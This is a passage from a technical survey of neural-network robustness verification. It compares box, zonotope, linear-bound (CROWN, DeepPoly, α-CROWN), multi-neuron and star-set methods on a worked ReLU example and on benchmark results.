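m = 0.75 − 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε3 − 0.5ε4 + 0.25ε5.

The minimum is 0.75 − 1.75 = −1, which is better than the box's −2.5 but still does not prove the property. The bounds for the sum h1 + h2 and for h3 show where the two domains lose precision:

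| | Exact | Zonotope | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 + h2 where the margin is lowest | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| h3 at the same point | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lowest margin | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |

The box includes points where h1 and h2 are both 2. The zonotope excludes them because x2 enters the two neurons with opposite signs. It also preserves the tendency of h3 to rise with x1.

The zonotope loses the dependence between the new noise terms. In the real network, ε3 equals |x1 + x2| − 1 and ε4 equals |x1 − x2| − 1. They can both be 1 only if x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each equal 2 or −2, which is impossible in the square. ε5 equals 2|x1| − 1, so it is −1 only when x1 = 0, but the minimum of −1 also requires x1 = 1. The zonotope treats all these terms as independent and combines their worst values.

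The loss persists even for a single input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* uses the fact that fixing the input's noise terms leaves a smaller zonotope for that input. In the example, setting ε1 = 1 and ε2 = 0 only bounds the margin between −1 and 1.5, although the network's actual margin at (1, 0) is 0.5.

Both methods can still prove robustness on a smaller square. If each input ranges from −r to r, the lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 4r with boxes and 1.5 − 2.5r with zonotopes, so boxes prove robustness for any r below 0.375 and zonotopes for any r below 0.6. The true minimum is 1.5 − r, so the network is robust for any r below 1.5.

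The errors accumulate in deeper networks. A loose range after one layer can make a stable neuron in the next layer appear unstable, and each apparently unstable neuron adds another noise term. The added terms also slow the analysis, since each operation on a zonotope takes time at least proportional to the number of neurons multiplied by the number of noise terms. Verifiers therefore merge some of the terms, which keeps the analysis sound but makes it less precise.

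### AI2 and DeepZ

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces the zonotope domain to Girard's 2005 work on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. Gehr and colleagues brought it to neural networks in 2018 with AI2, an analyser that could automatically prove safety and robustness properties of convolutional networks. AI2 represents each layer as a conditional affine transformation, a function that applies different affine rules under different conditions on its input. ReLU fits this form because it returns either its input or zero, and max pooling fits because it returns the largest of its inputs. AI2 could therefore use one construction for fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers.

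The ReLU rule derived above comes from DeepZ, which Singh and colleagues published in the same year. A similar method works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The verifier chooses a linear approximation, bounds its largest error and represents that error with a new noise term. A sigmoid needs this term for every neuron because it has no linear part where the approximation would be exact.

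### Training a network for box bounds

If the bounds are too loose, a developer can train a different network with tighter bounds. For each training example, the training program propagates a box around the input through the network and computes a lower bound on the margin across the box. It then adjusts the weights both to raise this bound and to classify the example correctly. The calculation takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training, and it consists of sums and ReLUs, so the usual gradient methods apply.

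In the example network, suppose that training can change the weight c of h1 and h2, so that m = 1.5 − ch1 − ch2 + h3. The box then gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 4c, which is positive for any c below 0.375. With c = 0.35, a box can prove in a few additions that m is positive, which neither domain could prove for the original network, where c = 1. Training can also push neurons away from zero so that fewer of them are unstable, which also helps more precise verifiers and exact solvers like that of Tjeng and colleagues.

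This training can lower accuracy because it penalises the looseness of the box as well as real weaknesses of the network. The original example network was already robust, and its low box bound came entirely from lost dependencies. Lowering c to 0.35 still makes the network respond less to evidence for the rival class, and the margin at (1, 1) rises from 0.5 to 1.8. The new network is therefore more likely to misclassify any inputs just outside the square that belong to the rival class. A larger training radius makes this problem worse because the penalty covers a wider region.

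Networks can still be useful despite the loss of accuracy. Lemesle and colleagues report an industrial project in which training based on abstract interpretation produced classifiers for 224 by 224 pixel images with 95% accuracy. The verifier proved the classifiers locally robust to small perturbations on more than 90% of the test set. Measuring how much accuracy the training method sacrificed would also require the accuracy of the same models after ordinary training. CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, trains networks with zonotopes instead of boxes, propagating them through the network on a graphics processor.

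### PyRAT and its family of zonotopes

The French atomic and alternative energies commission (CEA) has been developing PyRAT, the verifier that Lemesle and colleagues describe, since 2019. PyRAT came second in the 2024 competition and third in 2026. It always runs the box domain alongside the others because a box can give tighter bounds on a single neuron. In the example, the zonotope for h1 ranges from −1 to 2, but the box excludes the negative values.

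PyRAT also rewrites parts of the network to lose fewer dependencies. For example, one can write max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). The last two terms add up to b, but zonotope analysis approximates them separately and adds a noise term for each when b can take both signs. PyRAT uses ReLU(a − b) + b instead, which needs at most one new noise term.

For more precision, PyRAT offers constrained zonotopes, which add linear constraints on the noise terms. For each unstable ReLU, it adds h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, and these constraints remove the part of the enclosure that lies below the ReLU's graph. (Star sets, an older domain, also combine noise terms with linear constraints.) Finding the lowest margin now requires a linear program, but any non-negative multiple of a constraint already gives a valid bound. In the example, h3 ≥ a3 becomes

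0.25 − 0.5ε1 + 0.25ε5 ≥ 0.

Subtracting the left side from the margin leaves 0.5 − 0.5ε3 − 0.5ε4, which is at least −0.5. The left side is never negative, so the margin is also at least −0.5. A multiplier of 0.5 instead of 1 gives a weaker but still valid bound of −0.75. PyRAT improves the multipliers by gradient ascent, and the bound is sound whenever it stops. The best bound for the example is −0.5, so constrained zonotopes do not prove the property either. The mixed-integer solver's first estimate is also −0.5.

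Hybrid zonotopes go further and add noise terms that must be exactly −1 or 1. These terms can encode whether each ReLU is on or off, so the domain represents a ReLU network exactly. Reading off the lowest margin then means solving a mixed-integer program, which brings back the exponential worst case. Lemesle and colleagues compared the domains on three competition benchmarks:

| Properties proved | LinearizeNN (60 queries) | ACAS Xu (186 queries) | CIFAR-100 images (100 queries) |
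|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes | 10 | 42 | 8 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 11 | 22 | none, all timed out |
| Constrained zonotopes with case splitting | 58 | 138 | 32 |

The LinearizeNN networks approximate controllers and have four inputs. The CIFAR-100 network has 2.5 million parameters. On ACAS Xu, plain zonotopes took 27 seconds for all 186 queries, constrained zonotopes took 137 seconds and hybrid zonotopes took about five hours. But exactness helped on a network with three hidden layers of 25 neurons that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. Hybrid zonotopes proved all four of its properties in about 6 seconds, compared with about 95 seconds for the fastest splitting method. On larger networks, most of the gain came from splitting the query into smaller cases, each with a tighter enclosure.

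### Soundness in floating-point arithmetic

The soundness condition concerns real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. Urban and Miné note that some verification tools are sound only for idealised programs that compute with real numbers, and argue that developers must state such limits openly. PyRAT handles rounding by computing each result as two floating-point numbers, one rounded down and one rounded up, so the exact value always lies between them.

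This protection is available only on a CPU, where users can switch it off to save time. On a graphics processor (GPU), PyRAT cannot control the direction of rounding. The CIFAR-100 experiments ran on a GPU. In the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce for the 2026 competition, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on CPU, but they entered the tool on a machine with a GPU and use the GPU for larger networks. A competition result of "proved" therefore does not by itself show that PyRAT accounted for rounding.

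### Zonotopes for language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that are harder to enclose than a ReLU, such as softmax. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so each weight depends on all the scores. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) observe that plain zonotopes cannot handle softmax precisely and that hybrid zonotopes depend on mixed-integer solvers that are too slow for large models. They use Lagrangian duality instead, which also underlies PyRAT's multipliers.

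*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA to analyse blocks of GPT-2 with zonotopes. GPT-2 is a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Like DeepZ, CORA propagates zonotopes exactly through linear layers and encloses the other layers with a linear approximation and an error interval.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's choice of next token, from a vocabulary of 50,257, stays the same under small perturbations. It also tests BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, on classifying sentence sentiment. The perturbations for BERT-tiny change the vectors that represent the words, so the results do not cover replacing one word with another. The method combines zonotopes with the model's local slopes and widens its bounds by a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54% of the GPT-2 samples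 at a radius of 0.002. Raising the multiplier to 2 reduced this to 40% but eliminated the cases in which sampling or an attack contradicted a certificate, across 450 combinations of sample and radius on the two models.

Such a test cannot establish the soundness condition, which must hold for every input in the region. The multiplier of 2 was large enough in the cases tested, but it is not guaranteed to be large enough in others. These certificates therefore offer weaker assurance than a zonotope analysis with a proven error bound for every layer.

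## Linear bounds and the limits of convex relaxation

A zonotope encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. If the lines may have different slopes, the enclosure can fit some neurons more closely, and the verifier no longer carries a growing list of noise terms. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) brought this idea to neural networks with the verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly, respectively. Both verifiers bound every neuron by one linear function from below and one from above, then substitute these functions into the margin until only the network's inputs remain.

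### Two lines for each ReLU

If the input a of an unstable ReLU ranges from l to u, its output h satisfies

αa ≤ h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the same as the zonotope's. The lower line also passes through the origin, but its slope α can differ from the upper line's. For a stable neuron, both lines match the exact output, h = a or h = 0.

DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. That area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1, so DeepPoly uses 0 when u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise. A neuron whose range is mostly negative therefore gets the lower bound h ≥ 0, and one whose range is mostly positive gets h ≥ a.

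Both inequalities are true, so a verifier could keep both. Singh and colleagues decided against this because the number of combinations grows exponentially. If a later neuron sums p unstable neurons with positive weights, two lower bounds for each give 2^p lower bounds for the sum.

CROWN also adapts the lower slope to l and u. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used the same slope for both lines, as DeepZ does. On ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues certified radii up to 26% larger with CROWN than with Fast-Lin, using a similar amount of computation. CROWN and DeepPoly also handle smooth functions such as the sigmoid. On a range where the sigmoid curves downwards, the straight line between its two end points is a valid lower bound. If the range includes negative values, DeepPoly instead uses a line through the left end point, with the smaller of the sigmoid's slopes at the two ends.

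### Substituting back to the inputs

The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin as follows:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, plus a constant.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a linear function of the ReLUs' inputs.
3. Replace each of these inputs by its formula Wz + b, where z holds the values of the previous layer. This step is exact. Add up the weights that now fall on each entry of z.
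4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs are left.
5. Minimise the resulting linear function over the input region. On a box of radius ε, the minimum is the function's value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

Step 2 requires the range [l, u] of every unstable neuron. The verifier finds these ranges layer by layer, from first to last, by applying the same procedure to each neuron's input instead of the margin. The total time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. Stopping the substitution at an intermediate layer and inserting the known ranges there is faster but gives a looser bound.

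The verifier can prove a tighter bound by substituting into the margin than by substituting into each score separately. Singh and colleagues show this on a small network that also starts from x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Their analysis bounds the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, and alone they only show that the first score minus the second is at least −1. Substituting into this difference cancels a neuron that both scores share and proves that the difference is at least 1.

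The procedure suits graphics processors (GPUs) because it consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, with the sign of each weight determining which of two slopes to use. It needs no linear-programming solver, and the bounds for neurons in the same layer are independent, so a GPU can compute them all at once. Even without a GPU, Zhang and colleagues certified a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single CPU core. GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, is as precise as the original and significantly faster on most networks, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*.

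### The slope that decides the example

In the margin m = 1.5 − h1 − h2 + h3, the weights on h1 and h2 are negative, so these neurons need their upper lines. Their inputs range from −2 to 2, which gives h1 ≤ 0.5a1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 0.5a2 + 1. The weight on h3 is positive, so it needs its lower line, h3 ≥ αa3. Substitution gives

m ≥ 1.5 − (0.5a1 + 1) − (0.5a2 + 1) + αa3 = −0.5 − (1 − α)x1,

because a1 + a2 = 2x1 and a3 = x1. The worst input has x1 = 1, so the lower bound on the margin is −1.5 + α.

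DeepPoly's area rule does not determine α here, because the input of h3 ranges symmetrically from −1 to 1 and the area between the lines is therefore 1 for every α from 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues break ties in favour of α = 0, which gives a bound of −1.5. This is worse than the zonotope's −1, which corresponds to α = 0.5, although DeepPoly was more precise than the zonotope in their experiments. The best choice is α = 1, which gives −0.5.

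The area measures how well the lines fit one neuron in isolation and does not account for where in the input region the margin is lowest. In the example, the bound is lowest at x1 = 1, where the line h3 ≥ a3 is exact and the line h3 ≥ 0 is off by 1.

### α-CROWN: optimising the slopes

Since every slope α from 0 to 1 is sound, α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best bound. At each step, it computes the bound, works out how the bound changes with each α, adjusts every α in the direction that raises the bound, and moves any α outside the interval from 0 to 1 back into it. In the example, raising α by 0.25 raises the bound by 0.25, so four such steps from DeepPoly's choice of α = 0 reach α = 1 and a bound of −0.5. As with PyRAT's multipliers, the bound is valid whenever the search stops.

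The best slope may also lie strictly between 0 and 1. For example, h3 − 0.5x1 equals half the absolute value of x1, so its true minimum is 0. Replacing h3 with its lower line αx1 gives the lower bound (α − 0.5)x1. The minimum of this bound over the square is −0.5 for both of DeepPoly's options, α = 0 and α = 1, but α = 0.5 gives the exact answer of 0.

In a deep network the slopes of early neurons also affect the ranges of later ones. Ladner and colleagues reproduce a description of α,β-CROWN in which its developers say that they optimise the intermediate ranges and the final bound together by gradient ascent. The substitution runs on a GPU and uses the same software that trains neural networks, which already computes the necessary derivatives. (The β in the name refers to constraints from case splitting.)

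### The triangle relaxation

No choice of α gets the example above −0.5. To see whether the restriction to a single lower line is responsible, one can keep both lower bounds and let a linear program combine them. For an unstable ReLU this means

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, and h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so it is the tightest convex relaxation of that neuron alone. For h3, its area is 0.5, half that of the two-line enclosures.

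On the example, the linear program sets h1 and h2 to their upper limits, so h1 + h2 = 2 + x1, and sets h3 to max(0, x1). The margin is then −0.5 − x1 + max(0, x1), which equals −0.5 when x1 is zero or positive and is higher when x1 is negative. The minimum is again −0.5, so the triangle relaxation does not prove robustness either.

This is also why the mixed-integer solver's first estimate was −0.5. If the binary variable d in its encoding may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating d from the four inequalities leaves the triangle.

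### Why optimised slopes can match the linear program

The explanation is linear programming duality, which is behind PyRAT's multipliers. Multiplying the inequalities by any valid set of non-negative multipliers and adding them up gives a sound lower bound, and the best set gives exactly the minimum of the linear program.

In the example, h3 appears in the margin with weight 1 and has two lower bounds, h3 ≥ x1 and h3 ≥ 0. Their multipliers must add to 1 to match that weight. If the first multiplier is α, the second is 1 − α, and the weighted sum of the inequalities is h3 ≥ αx1, which is the lower line with slope α. Choosing a slope is therefore the same as choosing multipliers, and the best slope gives the linear program's value of −0.5.

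Substitution does this at every neuron of a deeper network. If a neuron has a positive weight c when it is substituted, the lower line corresponds to the multipliers cα and c(1 − α). If the weight is negative, its absolute value is the multiplier of the upper line. Optimised slopes can thus match the bound from the triangle's linear program without a solver, when both use the same ranges [l, u]. α-CROWN may give a tighter bound than a linear program with fixed ranges, because it improves the ranges as well. But it cannot give a tighter bound than a linear program that also computes every range with the triangle relaxation.

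### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this ceiling applies to a large family of verifiers. The family includes methods that replace each neuron with linear bounds, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, and methods that use Lagrange multipliers. The paper puts both into one framework and proves that, for ReLU networks, none can give a better bound than the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron.

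Surprisingly, the result also holds for the methods in the family that attach multipliers to the original problem with its exact ReLUs, so using the exact ReLUs instead of the triangle does not tighten the bounds. Once every constraint has a multiplier, each neuron can be minimised separately, which leaves a linear function of a and h to minimise over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it, and for a ReLU that convex set is the triangle.

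The theorem does not say how far the ceiling lies below the truth on trained networks. Salman and colleagues measured this by solving the linear program as tightly as their framework allows, with separate linear programs for the range of every hidden neuron. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and more than 22 years of processor time. For each network, they computed the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies somewhere in the ball around the image. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs:

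| Training and radius ε | Errors an attack found | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Upper bound from the best linear program | Upper bound from a fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | between 20.4% and 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.9% | between 16.3% and 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To minimise a provable error bound, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
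| To minimise a provable error bound, 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

On the network trained on adversarial examples, the exact solver proved robustness for at least 27% of the test images on which the best linear program failed. These failures were all due to the looseness of the relaxation. The linear program came within three percentage points of the exact answer on networks trained for provable bounds.

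A second experiment compared certified radii with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. On MNIST, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they were 1.5 to 2 times smaller for all networks. This evidence is weaker because the experiment used only ten images per dataset and an attack can miss closer counterexamples.

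The barrier covers DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and the dual methods, and the same argument extends to α-CROWN as long as it does not split cases. It does not cover:

- exact solvers, or verifiers that combine relaxation with case splitting;
- semidefinite relaxations, which use quadratic constraints and can relate neurons in the same layer;
- methods that bound how fast the network's output can change;
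- relaxations that treat a ReLU together with the linear layer before it, or several ReLUs together.

Salman and colleagues add that the barrier may not matter to someone who can choose how to train the network. Training with boxes, the loosest relaxation, had already produced some of the best provable error rates at the time.

### Relaxing two neurons together

The triangle fails on the example because it allows h1 and h2 to be large at the same time. Their inputs satisfy |a1| + |a2| ≤ 2 on the square, so they fill a diamond whose corners are (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). At these corners the sum h1 + h2 is 2, 2, 0 and 0. The function 1 + (a1 + a2)/2 takes the same four values. Since h1 + h2 is a convex function, it cannot rise above this linear function anywhere inside the diamond. This gives the joint constraint

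h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + (a1 + a2)/2 = 1 + x1.

Two separate triangles allow h1 + h2 to reach 2 + x1, which is higher by 1. With the joint constraint, the margin is at least 0.5 − x1 + h3, which is at least 0.5 because h3 ≥ x1. A linear program with one extra inequality therefore proves that the network is robust and finds the exact minimum.

A relaxation named k-ReLU generalises this step. It computes joint constraints on the inputs and outputs of up to k unstable neurons in one layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) describe it in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* as the first multi-neuron relaxation for networks. The verifier kPoly (2019) uses k-ReLU, and its successor PRIMA (2022) extends joint constraints to functions such as the sigmoid. The gain depends on how tightly the verifier bounds the joint region of the inputs. If its only bounds were that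 a1 and a2 each lie between −2 and 2, the corner (2, 2) would be possible and the joint constraint would be no better than two triangles. Larger groups capture more dependencies but require much more computation.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) takes a different approach that still relaxes one neuron at a time. It uses the weights and ranges of all the neuron's inputs, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum a. In the example, the upper line for h1 is replaced with two bounds, h1 ≤ 1 + x1 and h1 ≤ 1 + x2, and the upper line for h2 with h2 ≤ 1 + x1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. The new bounds are tighter almost everywhere, but at (0, 0) they still allow h1 = h2 = 1 with h3 = 0, so the margin bound stays at −0.5.

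| Relaxation | Lower bound on the example's margin |
|---|---|
| Box | −2.5 |
| DeepPoly, with its tie-break α = 0 | −1.5 |
| Zonotope | −1 |
| Optimised slopes (α-CROWN) | −0.5 |
| Triangle for each neuron | −0.5 |
| Each neuron together with its incoming values | −0.5 |
| h1 and h2 together | 0.5 (exact) |

The ranking changes on other functions. Mao and colleagues consider the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. k-ReLU gives the same bound for any k, because it works by grouping unstable neurons and this network has only one. Taking the neuron's inputs into account gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which yields the exact maximum of 1.

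### What convex relaxations can and cannot express

Writing the same function as a different network can avoid such failures, but only for some functions. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examined which functions have at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Among piecewise linear functions of one input, all the convex ones have such a network for DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation, and all of them have a single-layer one for multi-neuron relaxations. With two inputs, the triangle relaxation already fails on the maximum function. As Mao and colleagues recount the result, no ReLU network that computes this function lets a single-neuron relaxation find its exact bounds.

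Multi-neuron relaxations escape this limit in principle, yet they have one of their own. Mao and colleagues prove it for the strongest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which computes the tightest convex set for all neurons of a layer together. Their illustration uses the same input square as the example network and begins with two neurons:

- b1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5)
- b2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

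A second layer of four ReLUs then computes |b1 − 1| + |b2 − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives (b1, b2) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. No input reaches (1, 1), because b1 + b2 is at most 1 whenever both neurons are positive. The true minimum of the output is 1. If the margin is this output minus 0.5, the minimum margin is 0.5 and the network is robust, but no layer-by-layer convex relaxation can prove a lower bound above −0.5.

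The theorem states that for every input region with flat faces and every threshold, some ReLU network has an error above it. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large number makes the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not remove the problem. The tightest convex set for the whole network would give exact bounds, but computing it is as hard as the original query. Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing any smaller fixed fraction of the layers together, even 99%, can fail. One can take a network such as the one above and add layers between its two halves that copy their input unchanged, until no group of layers relaxed together spans both halves. The function stays the same, but the relaxation again includes the unreachable midpoint. Mao and colleagues call this the "universal convex barrier" and extend it to the sigmoid and tanh. They also formalised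 the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step mechanically.

Their positive theorem says that every ReLU network has an equivalent one on which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The proof adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so building the new network requires already knowing the range that verification is meant to compute. The theorem shows that suitable networks exist for every piecewise linear function, including the maximum function, which the triangle relaxation cannot handle exactly, but it does not give a way to find them.

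To guarantee an answer for an arbitrary network, a verifier based on convex relaxation therefore has to split the query into cases. Mao and colleagues compare the number of cases required under the worst splitting order. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never requires more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and on some networks it requires exponentially fewer. However, each case takes more computation to solve, and they leave a practical algorithm to future work.

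## Star sets: exact and approximate reachability

Splitting a query can cut the input region into pieces that a zonotope cannot describe. For instance, cutting the example's square along the line x1 + x2 = 0 gives two triangles, which are not zonotopes because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. A star set can describe each triangle exactly because it allows any linear constraints on the numbers that scale its directions. With star sets, a verifier can either split at every unstable ReLU and compute exactly which outputs the network can produce, or enclose each unstable ReLU in a triangle and keep a single set.

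### A centre, directions and constraints

A star set consists of a centre c, directions v1 to vm and a list of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. It contains every point

x = c + α1v1 + … + αmvm

whose coefficients α1 to αm satisfy the inequalities. The example's input square is a star with centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and constraints −1 ≤ α1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α2 ≤ 1. Because these constraints only form a box, this star is also a zonotope. Adding the constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 0 gives one of the two triangles, which is a star but not a zonotope.

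Every bounded polytope is a star as well. The usual description of a polytope lists its faces, with one linear inequality in x for each. If the origin serves as the centre and the coordinate axes as the directions, these inequalities become the constraints on the coefficients. The two descriptions cover the same sets, but they differ in how much work each operation takes:

| Operation | Zonotope | Polytope listed by its faces | Star set |
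|---|---|---|---|
| Apply an affine layer Wz + b | Multiply the centre and directions by W, add b to the centre | Rewrite every face in terms of the outputs | Same as for the zonotope |
| Keep only the points where a ≥ 0 | The result is usually not a zonotope | Add one inequality | Add one inequality |
| Find the range of one neuron | Add up absolute values | Solve two linear programs | Solve two linear programs |

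Rewriting a polytope's faces is easy if W is invertible, but many layers change the number of dimensions. The verifier may then have to eliminate variables, which can create many new faces. A star avoids this because its constraints apply to the coefficients, which an affine layer does not change. Liu and colleagues note that linear maps take less computation on stars than on polytopes described by their faces.

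Researchers first used star sets to analyse large linear dynamical systems. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied them to ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and implemented the method in NNV (Neural Network Verification), a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University.

### Exact reachability

The exact algorithm passes a list of stars through the network. At each affine layer, it updates the centre and directions of every star, then handles the layer's ReLUs one at a time. If a neuron's input *a* is never negative on a star, the star stays as it is. If *a* is never positive, the algorithm sets that neuron's entry to zero in the centre and in every direction. If *a* can take both signs, the algorithm splits the star into two copies. It adds the constraint *a* ≥ 0 to the first and leaves its entries unchanged. It adds *a* ≤ 0 to the second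 and sets the neuron's entries to zero.

On the example network, this works as follows:

1. The first layer turns the square into a star with centre (0, 0, 0), directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0), and the same box constraints. Its entries are a1 = α1 + α2, a2 = α1 − α2 and a3 = α1.
2. The first ReLU splits this star. One part has α1 + α2 ≥ 0. The other has α1 + α2 ≤ 0, and its directions become (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 0).
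3. The second ReLU splits both parts, which gives four stars.
4. The third ReLU splits only two of the four, because h3 must be on where h1 and h2 are both on, and off where both are off. This leaves six stars.
5. The last layer turns each star into a range of margins, and a linear program finds the minimum of each. These minima match those in the earlier table of on/off patterns.

The lowest margin is therefore 0.5, the true value. The two missing patterns contain only the point (0, 0), which the six stars already cover. Each ReLU in the first layer cuts the input region along a straight line. Three lines can cut a square into at most seven pieces, but here they all pass through (0, 0), so they make only six.

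The amount of computation depends on how many stars the network produces. With N neurons the worst case is 2^N stars, and each one requires a linear program to check the property. Each split adds one constraint and leaves the number of coefficients unchanged. If the verifier rechecks every neuron's range on every star, the example takes 14 linear programs to find the ranges and six more for the margins. The actual number of stars can be far below the worst case. On one ACAS Xu query, Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars from a network of 300 ReLUs. The stars are independent, so multiple processor cores can work on them in parallel.

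The method also works for other piecewise linear activation functions, with one star for each linear piece. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) formalizes this for several of them, which earlier work on stars had not fully done.

### The full set of counterexamples

Exact star analysis can return every violation, whereas the exact solvers described earlier stop at the first one they find. Suppose the constant in the example's margin were 0.75 instead of 1.5, making the lowest margin −0.25. On the star where all neurons are on, the margin is 0.75 − α1, so the condition m ≤ 0 adds the constraint α1 ≥ 0.75. The exact algorithm has introduced no new coefficients, so α1 and α2 still stand for the inputs x1 and x2. Every input that satisfies the star's constraints, with x1 between 0.75 and 1 and x2 between −x1 and x1, is therefore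 a counterexample.

Repeating this for all six stars gives five such regions, which together cover about 23% of the square. In general, the verifier adds the negated property to the constraints of each output star, discards the stars that become empty, and combines the remaining constraints with the centre and directions of the original input star.

Tran and colleagues demonstrated this on an ACAS Xu network with a property they chose so that it would fail. They reused 421 stars they had computed for a different property with the same input region, so they did not have to analyse the network again. This saves a lot of time, since computing the stars took about 95% of the verification time on average. Of the 421 stars, 60 reached the forbidden outputs, and constructing the full counterexample set from them took about one second. Tran and colleagues suggest using such sets to generate training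 data.

### Approximate reachability

The approximate algorithm never splits. For each unstable neuron, it introduces a new coefficient β for the neuron's output and adds the three constraints of the triangle relaxation. In the example this gives one star with five coefficients. The constraints on the new ones are:

- β1 ≥ 0, β1 ≥ α1 + α2, β1 ≤ 1 + 0.5(α1 + α2)
- β2 ≥ 0, β2 ≥ α1 − α2, β2 ≤ 1 + 0.5(α1 − α2)
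- β3 ≥ 0, β3 ≥ α1, β3 ≤ 0.5 + 0.5α1

The margin is 1.5 − β1 − β2 + β3, and its minimum under these constraints is −0.5, so the approximate star fails to prove the property. One point with this margin has α1 = 1, α2 = 0, β1 = β2 = 1.5 and β3 = 1. It corresponds to the input (1, 0), where the real network has h1 = h2 = 1 and a margin of 0.5. The point is therefore a spurious counterexample, and it shows why an approximate star cannot supply the full set of real counterexamples.

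The approximate star is still tighter than the zonotope, whose bound was −1. Because a zonotope is symmetric, it has to enclose each ReLU in a parallelogram, whereas a star can use the triangle inside it. If the constant in the margin rises from 1.5 to 2.25, all the bounds rise by 0.75. The approximate star's bound is then 0.25, which proves the property, while the zonotope's is −0.25, which does not.

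A network with N neurons adds at most N coefficients and 3N constraints to the input star. Finding the ranges takes at most two linear programs per neuron, and finding the margin takes one more, so the example needs seven. The number of linear programs no longer grows exponentially, but each program gets larger with each layer as coefficients and constraints accumulate.

The approximate algorithm computes each neuron's range by linear programming over the triangles of all earlier layers. This is essentially the same calculation as the best linear program in Salman and colleagues' experiments, so the convex relaxation barrier applies here too. *NNV* (2020), an early paper on the tool, describes how the algorithm can also enclose smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. The exact algorithm does not apply to these functions because they have no straight pieces.

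### The 2019 results on ACAS Xu

Tran and colleagues compared six methods on 17 ACAS Xu queries drawn from three of the ten properties. All 17 properties hold. The exact star and polytope methods ran on 90 processor cores, and the others on one:

| Method | Properties proved | Time per completed query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 17 | 42 to 5,986 s |
| Exact polytopes (one-hour limit) | 10 | 233 to 2,759 s |
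| Exact stars | 17 | 6 to 1,481 s |
| Approximate star | 14 | 5.5 to 14 s |
| DeepPoly, as re-implemented in NNV | 6 | 5 to 6.4 s |
| Zonotopes, as re-implemented in NNV | 5 | 0.05 to 0.1 s |

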